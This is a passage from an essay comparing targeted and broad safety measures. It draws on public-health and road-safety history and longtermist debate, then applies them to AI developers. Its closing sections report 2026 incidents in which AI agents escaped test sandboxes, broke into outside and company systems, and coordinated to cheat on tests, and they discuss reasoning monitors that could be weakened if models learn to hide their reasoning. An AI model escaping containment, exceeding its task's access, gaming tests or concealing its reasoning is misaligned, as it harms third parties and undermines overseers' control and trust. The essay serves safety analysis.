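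Aidt and colleagues found a similar but less extreme pattern in real towns, using data from the largest English cities outside London. Between 1880 and 1909, spending on sewers by itself accounted for about 13 per cent of the fall in mortality, and sewers did more good where the town had also invested in water. The sample included only 16 cities, or 11 excluding those with private waterworks.

The benefit also depended on who was exposed. NBER reports that chlorination in American cities had no visible effect on deaths among White infants but cut deaths among Black infants by 9 per cent. Black families may have been less able to boil their water, or their children may have been less well nourished.

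Recent trials give firmer evidence that clean water saves lives in poor countries. Most of these trials were too small to detect a change in deaths, so Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023), in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, pooled them. They found 52 randomised trials, obtained figures on deaths for 18, and estimated that treating water lowers the odds of a young child's death by about a quarter. One of their two methods gives a plausible range of 7 to 37 per cent. Figures on deaths from the other 34 trials might have changed the estimate. A single trial's estimate can be very imprecise. Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues (2021), in *Water Treatment and Child Mortality*, reported that free chlorine in rural Kenya cut deaths among young children by 63 per cent, but the uncertainty range runs from about a seventh of these deaths to all of them.

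*Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water*, a review of 35 studies that also covers sanitation and hygiene, reports that the interventions reduced the odds of childhood death by an average of 17 per cent. The benefit was most consistent where households received more water. This supports the broader interpretation of how clean water helps, because extra water helps mainly through washing.

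### Smallpox and malaria

The eradication of smallpox is the best historical case for a targeted measure. In 1967, when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against it, at least ten million people a year still caught the disease. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million. Many countries got rid of smallpox while still very poor, without waiting for living standards to rise.

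The smallpox campaign first aimed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of every population. In late 1966, the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine in eastern Nigeria, so he looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient. The disease disappeared from the region although more than half the population remained unvaccinated, and other countries took up the method. In Rose's terms, they moved from a population strategy to a high-risk one. They could do this because the people in danger were easy to find, since patients had an obvious rash and mostly infected those close to them. Animals did not carry the virus, and one vaccination gave protection for years.

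The World Health Organization also used a targeted approach against malaria. In 1955 it set out to eradicate the disease, relying heavily on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. The campaign ended malaria in much of Europe and several other places. But mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and parasites to the main drug, and most of tropical Africa was never properly included. The organisation gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. A measure aimed at one disease could therefore succeed completely or fail on a large scale, depending on how the disease responded.

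Smallpox vaccination also depended on health workers and the public. Health workers searched for cases from house to house, and in some countries the campaign paid people to report them. If villagers had hidden their sick relatives, health workers would not have found them, however good the vaccine was.

### Alma-Ata and the selective reply

In September 1978, delegates from 134 governments met at Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan, and called for health for all by 2000. In their declaration, they asked countries to build *comprehensive primary health care*, meaning basic care close to people's homes and the things that keep people well. They listed food, safe water, sanitation, education, care for mothers and children, vaccination and essential drugs, and they wanted communities to help run the services.

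A year later, two American researchers, Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren, argued that poor countries could not afford all this any time soon. They ranked infectious diseases by how many people each one killed or disabled and by how cheaply a health service could control it. They then drew up a short list of measures, including vaccination, encouragement of breastfeeding, drugs for malaria, and a mixture of sugar, salt and water for children with diarrhoea. They called this approach *selective primary health care* and presented it as an interim strategy. By their estimates, community water supply and sanitation cost more than ten times as much as these measures for each child's death prevented.

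Critics attacked both the list of priorities and the cost estimates. Walsh and Warren gave lower priority to respiratory infections, among the leading causes of death in children, because they saw no cheap way to control them. John Briscoe, a water engineer, replied in 1984 that they had counted the whole cost of a water supply as a health cost. Families want a tap mainly because it saves them hours of carrying water, and many will pay for one. If they cover most of the cost, the cost per death prevented falls sharply. Analysts can easily make the same error with any broad measure by counting all of its cost but only one of its benefits.

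The selective approach attracted more money. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, built its 1980s campaigns around a similar short list. The share of the world's infants receiving the standard three doses of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from about 20 per cent in 1980 to about 75 per cent in 1990. Coverage then stalled for roughly a decade, which suggests that campaigns can raise vaccination quickly but further gains need a lasting health service.

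Few countries carried out the whole Alma-Ata programme, so nobody knows how well it would have worked everywhere. Costa Rica came closest to succeeding, though it started several years before the declaration. Its government extended basic care to the countryside in the 1970s, and infant mortality fell from over 60 deaths per 1,000 births in 1970 to about 20 in 1980. The demographer Luis Rosero-Bixby credited primary care with about two-fifths of that fall. Costa Rica was also peaceful, democratic and well educated, and its primary care included the vaccines on the selective list.

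The record therefore suggests that selective care worked faster and gave donors results they could count. It doesn't show that selective care was better in the long run, because the comprehensive programme was never fairly tested.

### Haddon on cars and roads

William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the US government's road safety agency in 1966, treated injury much as epidemiologists treat disease. He argued that the cause of injury in a crash is energy reaching the body faster than the body can bear. Safety campaigns had concentrated on persuading motorists not to crash. Haddon divided a crash into the time before, during and after it, and looked for possible changes to the person, the vehicle and the surroundings at each stage. This method offers many ways to limit the harm from a driver's mistake, such as a steering column that collapses, a lamp post that breaks off,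 or an ambulance that arrives sooner. Like the hierarchy of controls, it favors measures that don't depend on people behaving well.

He had evidence that persuasion was weak. In the early 1970s, he and several colleagues used an American cable television system with two separate lines. For nine months, they showed carefully made seat belt advertisements to households on only one of the lines. Observers watching passing cars found no difference in belt use between the two groups.

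Changing the road has worked much better. In 2001, Richard Retting and colleagues reported on 24 American junctions where engineers had installed roundabouts. Crashes fell by 38 per cent and injury crashes by 76 per cent, after allowing for the tendency of the worst junctions to improve anyway. A roundabout forces drivers to slow down and makes it hard for them to hit one another head-on or from the side.

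The evidence on vehicles is more complicated. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the agency that Haddon had helped to create, estimated that safety technology in cars saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of these, but they work only when people fasten them. In 1983 only about 14 per cent of Americans in cars did so. States then began to require it by law, and by 2012 the figure was about 86 per cent. The largest gain thus required both a device and a change in behaviour, which laws brought about after advertisements had failed to.

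The long trend is also hard to attribute to federal car standards. Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by nearly 80 per cent between 1966 and 2012, but they had already fallen by more than three-quarters between 1921 and 1966, before those standards existed. McKeown raised the same difficulty about crediting medicine for the fall in deaths from infectious disease. Comparisons of people in the same crash, or of the same junction before and after a change, give better evidence, and they support Haddon.

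### What carries over to technology

Cutler, Miller and their critics had decades of records from large cities, most of which had thousands of deaths a year, yet their estimates of how much clean water reduced mortality still differ by a factor of about three. Researchers who study explosions at chemical plants have only a handful of cases, and those who study a new technology that has never caused a disaster have none. A historical analogy is therefore unlikely to give a reliable figure for how much a safety programme will achieve.

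People working on disease control could also try again after a failure. A vaccination team that missed a village could return the next month, and Foege could learn from one outbreak how to deal with the next. Germs mostly spread the same way in 1930 as in 1900. When they changed, as with malaria, a measure that had worked stopped working. Engineers who redesign a technology every few years face the same problem, since what they learned about one model may not apply to the next.

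Haddon's argument holds up best because it rests more on physics than on counts of past accidents. His questions apply to a poisonous gas or a spinning turbine as well as to a car, because in each case something harmful has to reach a person. They are less useful when nobody knows what the harm would look like.

The lesson of clean water applies partly to complex technologies. London built its great sewers in the 1860s largely because officials believed that foul smells caused disease. They were wrong, but the sewers kept human waste out of the drinking water, and cholera did not return in force after 1866. Keeping people away from something dangerous can work even when the theory behind it is mistaken, which is encouraging for a technology that nobody fully understands. The comparison is limited because Londoners already knew from repeated epidemics that something was badly wrong, and roughly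 where. The reasoning about several routes of infection also applies to an industrial plant. If gas can escape through a valve, a flange and a vent, a study of repairing only the valve may greatly understate the benefit of repairing all three.

Smallpox is a poor model for most technological risks because it was a single, known disease that did not adapt, and the campaign against it could recover from local failures. William Foege's method of finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it is a more useful model than the eradication. When one machine fails, engineers can immediately check for others with the same weakness. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after its first crash, and a second crash followed less than five months later.

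The lesson of Alma-Ata also applies fairly well to complex technologies. Vaccines needed people to deliver them, just as a shut-off valve needs people to test it. But health ministries could see that vaccination had stalled because they counted the children vaccinated, while managers of a plant that doesn't record its valve tests have no similar count to check.

The analogy with disease control is weakest for wealth, because economic growth adds to the number of machines that can fail, whereas it did not add to the amount of smallpox in the world. A richer country can pay for inspectors, spare parts and better-trained crews, but it also builds more plants and buys more cars.

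## Whether specific risks can be foreseen well enough to target

Health workers could target smallpox with a vaccine because they already knew the disease. People trying to prevent technological disasters in the next century may not know which technology will fail, or how. A specific precaution may then protect against the wrong threat, while better schools or calmer relations between governments might help with whatever threat arises.

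### Three people who could not have known

The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions collects three versions of this argument, developed independently at about the same time. Beckstead imagines that someone in 1500 writes a novel featuring a telephone, and that a reader decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. The reader knows too little about how to build a telephone to draft useful designs. Beckstead thinks the reader would do better to become a teacher or fight political and religious threats to science, and leave telephones to people who will know more.

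Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, describes an altruist in 1800 who knows almost none of modern economics, physics or biology. If he tried to pick the specific issue that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly be wrong, but he might correctly guess that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom would still be important. In a harsher version by the essayist Gwern Branwen, an Englishman in 1500 wants to save humanity from destruction, so he spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He could instead have contributed a little to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and rockets by working, investing or making scientific discoveries.

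All three assume that nobody can foresee distant particulars, which is convincing over several centuries. They also assume that general capacities will keep their value, but that is itself a forecast, and the three writers disagree about which capacities to build. Branwen recommends growth and science. Tomasik leaves economic growth and technology off his list because they may bring new dangers sooner. He reports that Beckstead's 2013 talk proposed four goals: better coordination, more capable people, better motives and better information. Tomasik accepts coordination and motives but is less sure of the other two, since capable and well-informed people can also do more damage. Beckstead recognised this problem but thought growth was very likely good overall because it makes people more cooperative and tolerant.

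The example of 1800 also makes an uneven comparison between a specific project that would probably fail and a general aim that would be good if achieved. Europe was at war in 1800, and Tomasik doesn't estimate how much peace one man could have brought about or how long it would have lasted.

An altruist could also have chosen a good specific project. Edward Jenner had published his account of smallpox vaccination in 1798, and an altruist who spent his life spreading the vaccine would have worked on a problem that mattered for the next 177 years. He could have chosen this work without a forecast, just by knowing what was killing people at the time. Tomasik allows for such cases, since he accepts that a good guess about a specific problem could achieve a great deal.

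### Dangers that already have names

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Natural causes such as asteroids contribute very little to this. He puts the risk from AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests at 1 in 10, more than all the other risks combined, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change.

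Ord thinks comparisons with earlier centuries may mislead because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Specific work on those technologies should achieve much more than similar work could have in 1500 or 1800. A biologist today can study real viruses and the laboratories that handle them, whereas Beckstead's reader had no telephone to examine.

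Ord's figures are personal judgements. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four people for an organised criticism exercise, notes that experts on politics and economics often forecast less well than simple rules. There is also no record against which to check forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe. The four could not agree on whether such numbers are better than none.

Ord's reply doesn't depend on accurate numbers, however. If he had overestimated the risk from AI tenfold, most of the remaining risk would still come from technologies he can name. A large danger that nobody has yet listed would be a more serious problem for him. A list drawn up in 1930 would probably have left out nuclear weapons, because scientists did not discover fission until 1938. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945.

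The history of those weapons includes a real case rather like Beckstead's. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, 31 years before the first real ones. He had the name and some idea of the destruction, but his bombs worked quite differently. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next year, and then tried to keep the details secret. As a specialist, he knew enough 12 years before the first bombs to take a specific precaution, though it did not prevent them. One case proves little, especially one that people remember because Wells was right.

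A targeted measure usually requires knowing how a technology will fail, as well as which technology is risky. Boeing's engineers could not have inferred from the general risk of crashes that a single faulty sensor would lead software to push the nose of the 737 MAX down.

For this reason, the four critics would first build resilience, the ability to survive a disaster and recover from it. They would secure supplies of food, water, medicine and energy that people could use after almost any catastrophe, and then work on specific risks. This broad measure would help even with unknown hazards, but it does not prevent catastrophes and is useless if nobody survives. The critics also admit that their approach treats the loss of part of the population as acceptable.

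### Ten thousand times the money

Ord also points out that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work. He argues that even people who disagree somewhat about the merits of the two should give the next pound to targeted work, because its best opportunities are less likely to have been funded already.

A simple model shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose the benefit from spending *x* on a cause grows with the logarithm of *x*:

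benefit = *a* ln *x*

The value of one more pound is then *a*/*x*. The coefficient *a* measures how much good the cause does each time its funding doubles, since a doubling always adds *a* ln 2, or about 0.69*a*. If a broad cause has 10,000 times the funding of a targeted one, an extra pound does equal good in both only when

*a*(broad) ÷ *a*(targeted) = 10,000.

In other words, doubling all the broad spending would have to do 10,000 times as much good as doubling all the targeted spending.

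This condition is hard to meet for existential risk alone. Ord estimates the total risk at 1 in 6, and spending cannot remove more than that. Doubling broad spending can therefore reduce risk as much per pound as doubling targeted spending only if the targeted doubling lowers the risk by no more than 1 in 60,000. If the model is right, anyone who expects twice as much work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI to lower the risk by more than this should give the next pound to targeted work. The comparison leaves out the other benefits of schools and hospitals.

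The logarithmic curve is the first assumption to test. Two philosophers, Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, trace it to Nicholas Rescher's proposal that scientific knowledge grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Owen Cotton-Barratt later argued that something similar holds for problems of unknown difficulty, but only when spending is neither very small nor very large. Greaves and Tarsney use the curve for lack of a better one and call the case for it far from conclusive. Other curves give very different answers:

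| How the value of an extra pound changes | Coefficient a broad cause needs at 10,000 times the funding |
|---|---|
| It stays the same as spending grows | the same |
| It halves each time spending quadruples | 100 times larger |
| It halves each time spending doubles (logarithmic) | 10,000 times larger |

Spending on targeted work may also be too low to fall on the logarithmic part of the curve. The first few researchers on a new danger may achieve little because they have no data, equipment or colleagues. An extra pound would then do less good than *a*/*x*, although it might help the field reach a more productive size.

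Another assumption concerns where the broad money goes. Ord says the world spends less than 0.001 per cent of its output on targeted work. Ten thousand times 0.001 per cent is 10 per cent of world output, so a broad category of that size must include many ordinary schools, hospitals and laboratories, and most of their work has little to do with preventing catastrophes. Suppose, as an invented figure, that only 1 per cent of this money builds capacities that matter for existential risk.

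It is tempting to conclude that broad work is then only 100 times better funded than targeted work. This is true for a donor who can give directly to the relevant 1 per cent. But if her money is spread like everyone else's, only a hundredth of each pound reaches the relevant work, where it does 100 times as much good as the simple model implies:

0.01 × *a* ÷ (0.01*x*) = *a*/*x*.

The two effects cancel out. When general spending misses the relevant capacities, that is therefore a reason to look for neglected parts of broad work, not to spend more on everything. Finding those parts requires some idea of what the capacities will be for.

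Greaves and Tarsney suggest two such parts. One is long-term forecasting, which could be improved by training more forecasters and using their results. The other is health systems in poor countries. More than half the world's countries fall short of the minimum standards in the International Health Regulations, so an outbreak could spread before anyone detected it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whom they cite, compared the cost of bringing every country up to those standards with the cost of bed nets and cash gifts. On most of the extinction-risk estimates they surveyed, better health systems would save more expected lives per dollar, even counting only the reduction in extinction risk from pandemics.

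The neglect of a risk is a reason to spend more on it, but that reason weakens as targeted spending grows. Greaves and Tarsney work through an example in which the world spends 0.001 per cent of its output on existential risk, with logarithmic returns to both that spending and ordinary consumption. The ideal level is about 0.25 per cent of world output if an extra dollar spent on the risk does 10 times as much good as a dollar for someone in extreme poverty, and about 71 per cent if it does 10,000 times as much. Both ratios have supporters, so the assumption of logarithmic returns alone doesn't determine how much spending should shift to targeted work.

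Greaves and Tarsney think it somewhat more likely that highly focused work would soon run into diminishing returns. After a modest investment in it, the best remaining ways to reduce existential risk would be things like good government, education and a healthy economy. If they are right, Ord's argument supports doing more targeted work now, but it doesn't support neglecting broad work indefinitely.

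### Risk factors

Ord uses the term *risk factor* for a condition that makes existential catastrophe more likely without being a direct threat itself, and *security factor* for one that makes it less likely. Addressing a risk factor is broader than targeting a specific weapon but narrower than improving general wisdom. In a chemical plant, a power supply shared by several safety devices is rather like a risk factor, because a power cut does no direct harm but makes a leak, a fire or an explosion harder to stop.

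War between great powers is the standard example. It could lead directly to a nuclear exchange, and it could also make governments rush new weapons into use and stop sharing information about outbreaks. Someone who can't say which weapon would do the most harm may still be confident that such a war would make all of them more dangerous.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a great-power war this century, and that the risk of existential catastrophe is 10 per cent without the war and 20 per cent with it. The overall risk is

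0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

The possibility of war adds 2 percentage points of risk, and halving the chance of war would remove 1 of them. These points are already included in the risks from nuclear weapons, pandemics and so on, so listing war alongside those risks would count them twice.

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a best guess of 0.05 to 2 per cent for the chance that war directly causes a catastrophe in the next century. The top of this range is 40 times the bottom, so even a familiar danger is hard to estimate. The page also notes that thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on preventing war, which weakens the argument that the problem is neglected. But few people understand both international conflict and advanced AI, so a donor could still support that neglected speciality.

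Greaves and Tarsney describe several ways to make such a war less likely, including calming regional conflicts, protecting democracy in the great powers and encouraging cultural exchange. They also think better education would reduce existential risk, because informed voters might demand better policies and some students would go on to manage the risks. They are fairly confident about the direction of these effects but not about their size.

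Even the direction of economic growth's effect on risk is uncertain. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that faster growth would shorten a dangerous period in history, after which the risk would fall close to zero. Greaves and Tarsney reply that this considers only one factor. If people's values tend to improve over time, for example, faster growth might bring powerful AI before those in charge were ready to use it well. This uncertainty is the main difficulty with Branwen's advice. His Englishman would have contributed to the growth that paid for vaccines and rockets, but also for nuclear weapons.

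### Improving a future that people survive to see

Some people defend broad work by arguing that extinction is not the only thing at stake. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that people who care about the far future should also try to influence which values and institutions last. They think this century may bring *lock-in*, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and that this is at least as likely as extinction.

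They illustrate the point with a world government. Suppose it would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5 per cent worse. If a full future is worth 100 units, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone who considered only extinction risk would choose the worse option. The same can happen with any targeted measure that has a large effect outside its target.

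Most social changes fade, but MacAskill and Assadi suggest two ways these could last, both of which depend on forecasts about technology that nobody has built yet. First, AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can store copies of themselves and check that their goals have not changed. Second, groups that settle distant star systems might be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, so an early division of space could be permanent.

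Their conclusion doesn't clearly favour broad measures over targeted ones. They recommend encouraging moral reflection, which is a broad measure, but also two precautions against specific mistakes: clauses that would require governments to renew major treaties, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, doubts that anyone knows how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. He thinks people know the likely sources of existential risk and have at least some ways to reduce it. But the futures in which humanity survives are far more varied, and a measure that helps in one might do harm in another. People also have little experience of steering societies over thousands of years.

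In the comments, Nick Laing agreed with much of Manheim's argument but noted that people had often improved the future by changing laws and customs in their own time, and he listed reforms such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women. Derek Shiller expected technology to help people design institutions that keep to their goals for longer. Nuño Sempere questioned the other half of the comparison, the risk of extinction, because unknown dangers may account for part of that risk too.

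Manheim's criticism applies more strongly to MacAskill and Assadi than to broad measures in general. He doubts efforts to improve the future if humanity survives, not efforts to make survival more likely. A better system for detecting outbreaks, for example, has a known purpose, and health officials can test whether it works. However, his worry that a measure could help in one future and do harm in another applies to economic growth.

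### Ten years ahead and a hundred

The break-even rule from public health also works here if we replace the high-risk group's share of cases with the chance that we have correctly guessed what will go wrong.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a targeted measure cuts a risk by 20 per cent if it rests on a correct guess about the danger and does nothing otherwise, while a broad measure that costs the same always cuts the risk by 1 per cent. The targeted measure is better if the guess has more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. If that chance is 80 per cent for a danger that exists today and halves with each decade until the danger arises, the targeted measure is better only for dangers less than 40 years away.

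| Years ahead | Chance the guess is right | Targeted measure cuts risk by | Broad measure that lasts | Broad measure that halves every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 16% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 80 | 0.3% | 0.06% | 1% | 0.06% |

The broad measure becomes the better choice after 40 years if it keeps its full effect, and after 80 years if it fades. It could well fade, as NASA's safety programme and the course for nursing-home supervisors both did. The historical argument allows for specific guesses going out of date but not for general capacities fading, so it tends to make the broad measure look better too soon.

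When harm would occur may matter less than how long people have to prevent it. Beckstead compares helping people in the distant future with helping a foreign country that nobody has visited recently. He would usually leave future people to solve their own problems, except for problems that only people alive now can work on, such as climate change that will affect people a century from now. Similarly, the worst accident at a chemical plant built beside a town may be forty years away, but moving the plant will be far more expensive once it is running.

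It may be better to save money for later generations if they will still have time to act. Greaves and Tarsney discuss *patient philanthropy*, in which donors invest now and let their successors choose what to fund. A fund that grows at 3 per cent a year above inflation more than triples in 40 years, and by then its managers should know more about which dangers are real. However, a government might seize the fund, its managers might misuse it, or the catastrophe might happen before the money can help.

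### Testing old forecasts

There is little evidence on how fast the chance of guessing correctly falls as the forecast period gets longer. The four critics of Ord write that there is no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. Even if they are right, the lack of evidence could mean either that long-range forecasts are useless or that researchers have tested too few of them.

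Researchers could learn more about how well specific risks can be foreseen by studying forecasts made decades ago. They would need to collect every forecast from each source, such as an old government list of technological dangers, because otherwise they would mostly find the famous successes. For each one, they could check whether the forecaster named the right technology, the right kind of accident and a precaution that would have worked. They could then compare the results with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that the next twenty years will bring the same kinds of accident as the last twenty.

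Such a study would need many forecasts. Suppose forecasters gave each event in a set a 10 per cent chance, but only 5 per cent of them happened. Researchers would need about 240 independent forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error, using the usual 5 per cent limit for false alarms. They can't get that many cases from existential catastrophes, so they would have to study smaller disasters and hope that the results also apply to existential ones.

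The researchers would also have to allow for warnings that people acted on. If an engineer predicts a collision and an airline fits a device that prevents it, the forecast looks wrong although the engineer was right. They could partly correct for this by recording which precautions people took after each warning.

The claim that general capacities keep their value also needs testing. Researchers could take capacities that people recommended in 1980, such as better technical education or closer cooperation between governments, and check whether places that built them coped better with unpredicted accidents. If those places did no better, and forecasters had often named the right kind of accident twenty years ahead, the case for targeting would extend well beyond the next few years. If the forecasters did no better than the simple rule, targeted work would still make sense for dangers people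 can already examine, but planning for later dangers would have to rely much more on broad measures.

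## How the disagreement bears on AI developers

People began to argue about targeted and broad measures in AI when most of the accidents they feared were hypothetical, though AI developers now have accidents of their own to examine. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who also co-wrote the paper that applied the risk equation to AI, and Thomas Woodside made the case for broad measures. Researchers often asked how a project would directly reduce existential risk, and expected the answer to be a short chain of events. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this was well meant but too restrictive. They argued that AI safety involves more than finding mechanisms to add to a model, just as computer security involves more than firewalls.

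In other fields, researchers can measure the effect of an indirect cause by studying many cases. Comparisons of many smokers and non-smokers show that smoking causes cancer, even though nobody can prove that it caused a particular person's cancer. Researchers cannot study existential catastrophes this way, because nobody would be left after the first to record a second. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore proposed relying on factors that had improved safety in many other industries.

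This is a sensible place to start, but the evidence from other industries is weaker than they suggested. Trials of culture programmes have mostly measured surrogate outcomes, and aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. One reader asked what use such methods are if the first serious failure leaves no chance to learn from it. That objection applies equally to targeted measures, because engineers also improve those by trial and error.

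### Contributing factors and the danger of drift

Hendrycks and Woodside listed more than a dozen factors that affect how safe a technology is. Some are pressures from deadlines, competitors and the public. Others concern the organisation, such as how many people work on safety, how much computing power they get and whether managers punish whistleblowers. But the list also includes engineering factors, such as layers of defence, back-up systems and the cost of safety features.

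Technical measures can be broad. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, software that flags unusual behaviour in an AI system. It can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had listed, trigger a shutdown and make inspections cheaper. Organisational measures can likewise be targeted, as when a company requires two people to check a particular setting.

The two writers also saw a danger in their own advice, since work only loosely connected to its purpose can lose that connection, especially if the people doing it never shared the purpose. They wanted researchers and funders who care about existential risk to keep checking that the work was still relevant. This restores part of the requirement they had objected to, because someone must still be able to explain how the work helps, even if the explanation is long.

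They thought the right balance depended on the stage of the technology. Experiments on making particular systems safe would have had little point before deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. In 2022 they still expected more from better culture and incentives than from methods for particular systems, though they wanted people to pursue several kinds of work at once.

### Why safety culture is hard to build in AI

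David Manheim agreed in 2023 that culture matters. He argued that if people don't care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, as when car companies cheated on emissions tests. But he thought a safety culture would be harder to build in AI than in aviation or nuclear power, for several reasons.

People in AI disagree about what the risks are. They also have less reason to be careful than workers who face a danger themselves, because most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Other industries build safety cultures around routines for current dangers, such as checklists and exercises, but Manheim thought these did not suit most AI risks. AI companies had also inherited habits that are hard to change, including openness from universities and haste from start-ups.

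Manheim still saw promise in audits and *red-teaming*, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses. An audit may change little at a company that doesn't care about safety, but it can make the neglect public.

Two of his obstacles now look smaller. The danger is no longer only in the future, because AI models under test broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Staff can also guard against it with a routine, such as checking before each test that the model cannot reach the internet. But much of the harm still falls on outsiders.

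### Is the debate too technical?

In January 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, which focused on technical ways to reduce risk. Dobbe (2025) replied a week later in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He follows Leveson in treating safety as a property of a whole sociotechnical system.

Dobbe objected to how the experts defined "system" and "safety". The experts defined a system as one or more AI models with components such as user interfaces and content filters, and safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. These definitions leave out users and the organisations they work in, and make it easy to overlook remedies such as training requirements, working rules and bans.

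Dobbe also accused the experts of confusing safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get updated measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. He acknowledged that the experts had mentioned competitive pressure and recognised the need for a system-wide approach, although they left that need out of their summary.

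He concludes that engineers should often avoid general-purpose AI in safety-critical work and build simpler models instead. This is substitution, which ranks second in the hierarchy of controls.

CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from a research centre at Northwestern University, recommends nearly the opposite approach. It calls for work on specific types of harm instead of trying to solve the problem at the system level. Developers could then consult a list of known harms while building a product, which would help them avoid repeating mistakes. But somebody has to notice each new kind of harm before it can be added to the list.

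Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, side with Dobbe. AUC is a common measure of model performance. They looked at disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger and found habits they also see in AI companies, including constant haste, hostility to bad news and a belief that safe parts make a safe system. They don't dismiss technical work, but they ask what use a safety test is if managers routinely release products that fail it.

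They are also unusually frank that managers can't simply install a culture, and that its elements are not "deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". For example, a company might appoint an official critic, but experiments have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent isn't genuine. This argument is a useful warning to anyone selling a culture programme. It also makes their own recommendations hard to test, since they can attribute any failure to the surrounding culture.

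Their most practical example comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance on an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will accept. If they promise that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the budget is about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, the company delays new features. Managers can overrule this, but they must review the decision afterwards. An AI developer could similarly agree to stop a series of tests after a set number of unexplained attempts by the model to reach the internet.

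The error budget works partly because a company loses money when its website fails. It may lose much less when its AI model harms somebody else. Kroll and colleagues accept this and expect regulation or outside pressure may be needed in such cases. They also reject discussion of disasters from hypothetical future AI, but those disasters were the main concern of Hendrycks and Woodside. People who favour broad measures in AI therefore disagree about which harms those measures should prevent.

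### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as *agents*, which carry out long tasks with software tools. They were kept in isolated environments called *sandboxes*, but some escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network.

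METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

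The weak point was different at each organization. OpenAI had tried to seal its sandbox, but the software had unknown flaws. In Anthropic's three incidents, an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Repairing the sandbox software would have prevented only OpenAI's incident. In every case, however, the testers had removed or reduced the model's usual safeguards to see what it could do, and the model had gone beyond the limits of its task.

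Kroll and colleagues reject the view that AI is new enough to need its own science of safety. The OpenAI incident does, however, differ from a chemical leak in that agents can search for a weakness and share what they find. Suppose each agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents does so is about 11 per cent. If the agents can communicate, one success may free many of the others. Engineers who calculated the risk for each sandbox separately would miss this common-cause failure.

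### The case for technical safeguards

The incidents also produced the best recent evidence for technical safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not applied the protections in its public products to these tests. Its researchers later found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

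These are large effects, but OpenAI measured them itself after the incident, and its staff had used their knowledge of it to make their monitors better at spotting that kind of behaviour. Greenblatt notes that the independent investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were or what OpenAI planned to do next.

Monitoring a model's reasoning also works only if the reasoning is honest. Anthropic tries not to train models on their own written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide what they are doing, but it found that it had accidentally done so with some models. A training mistake could therefore weaken the monitoring meant to detect the effects of other training mistakes.

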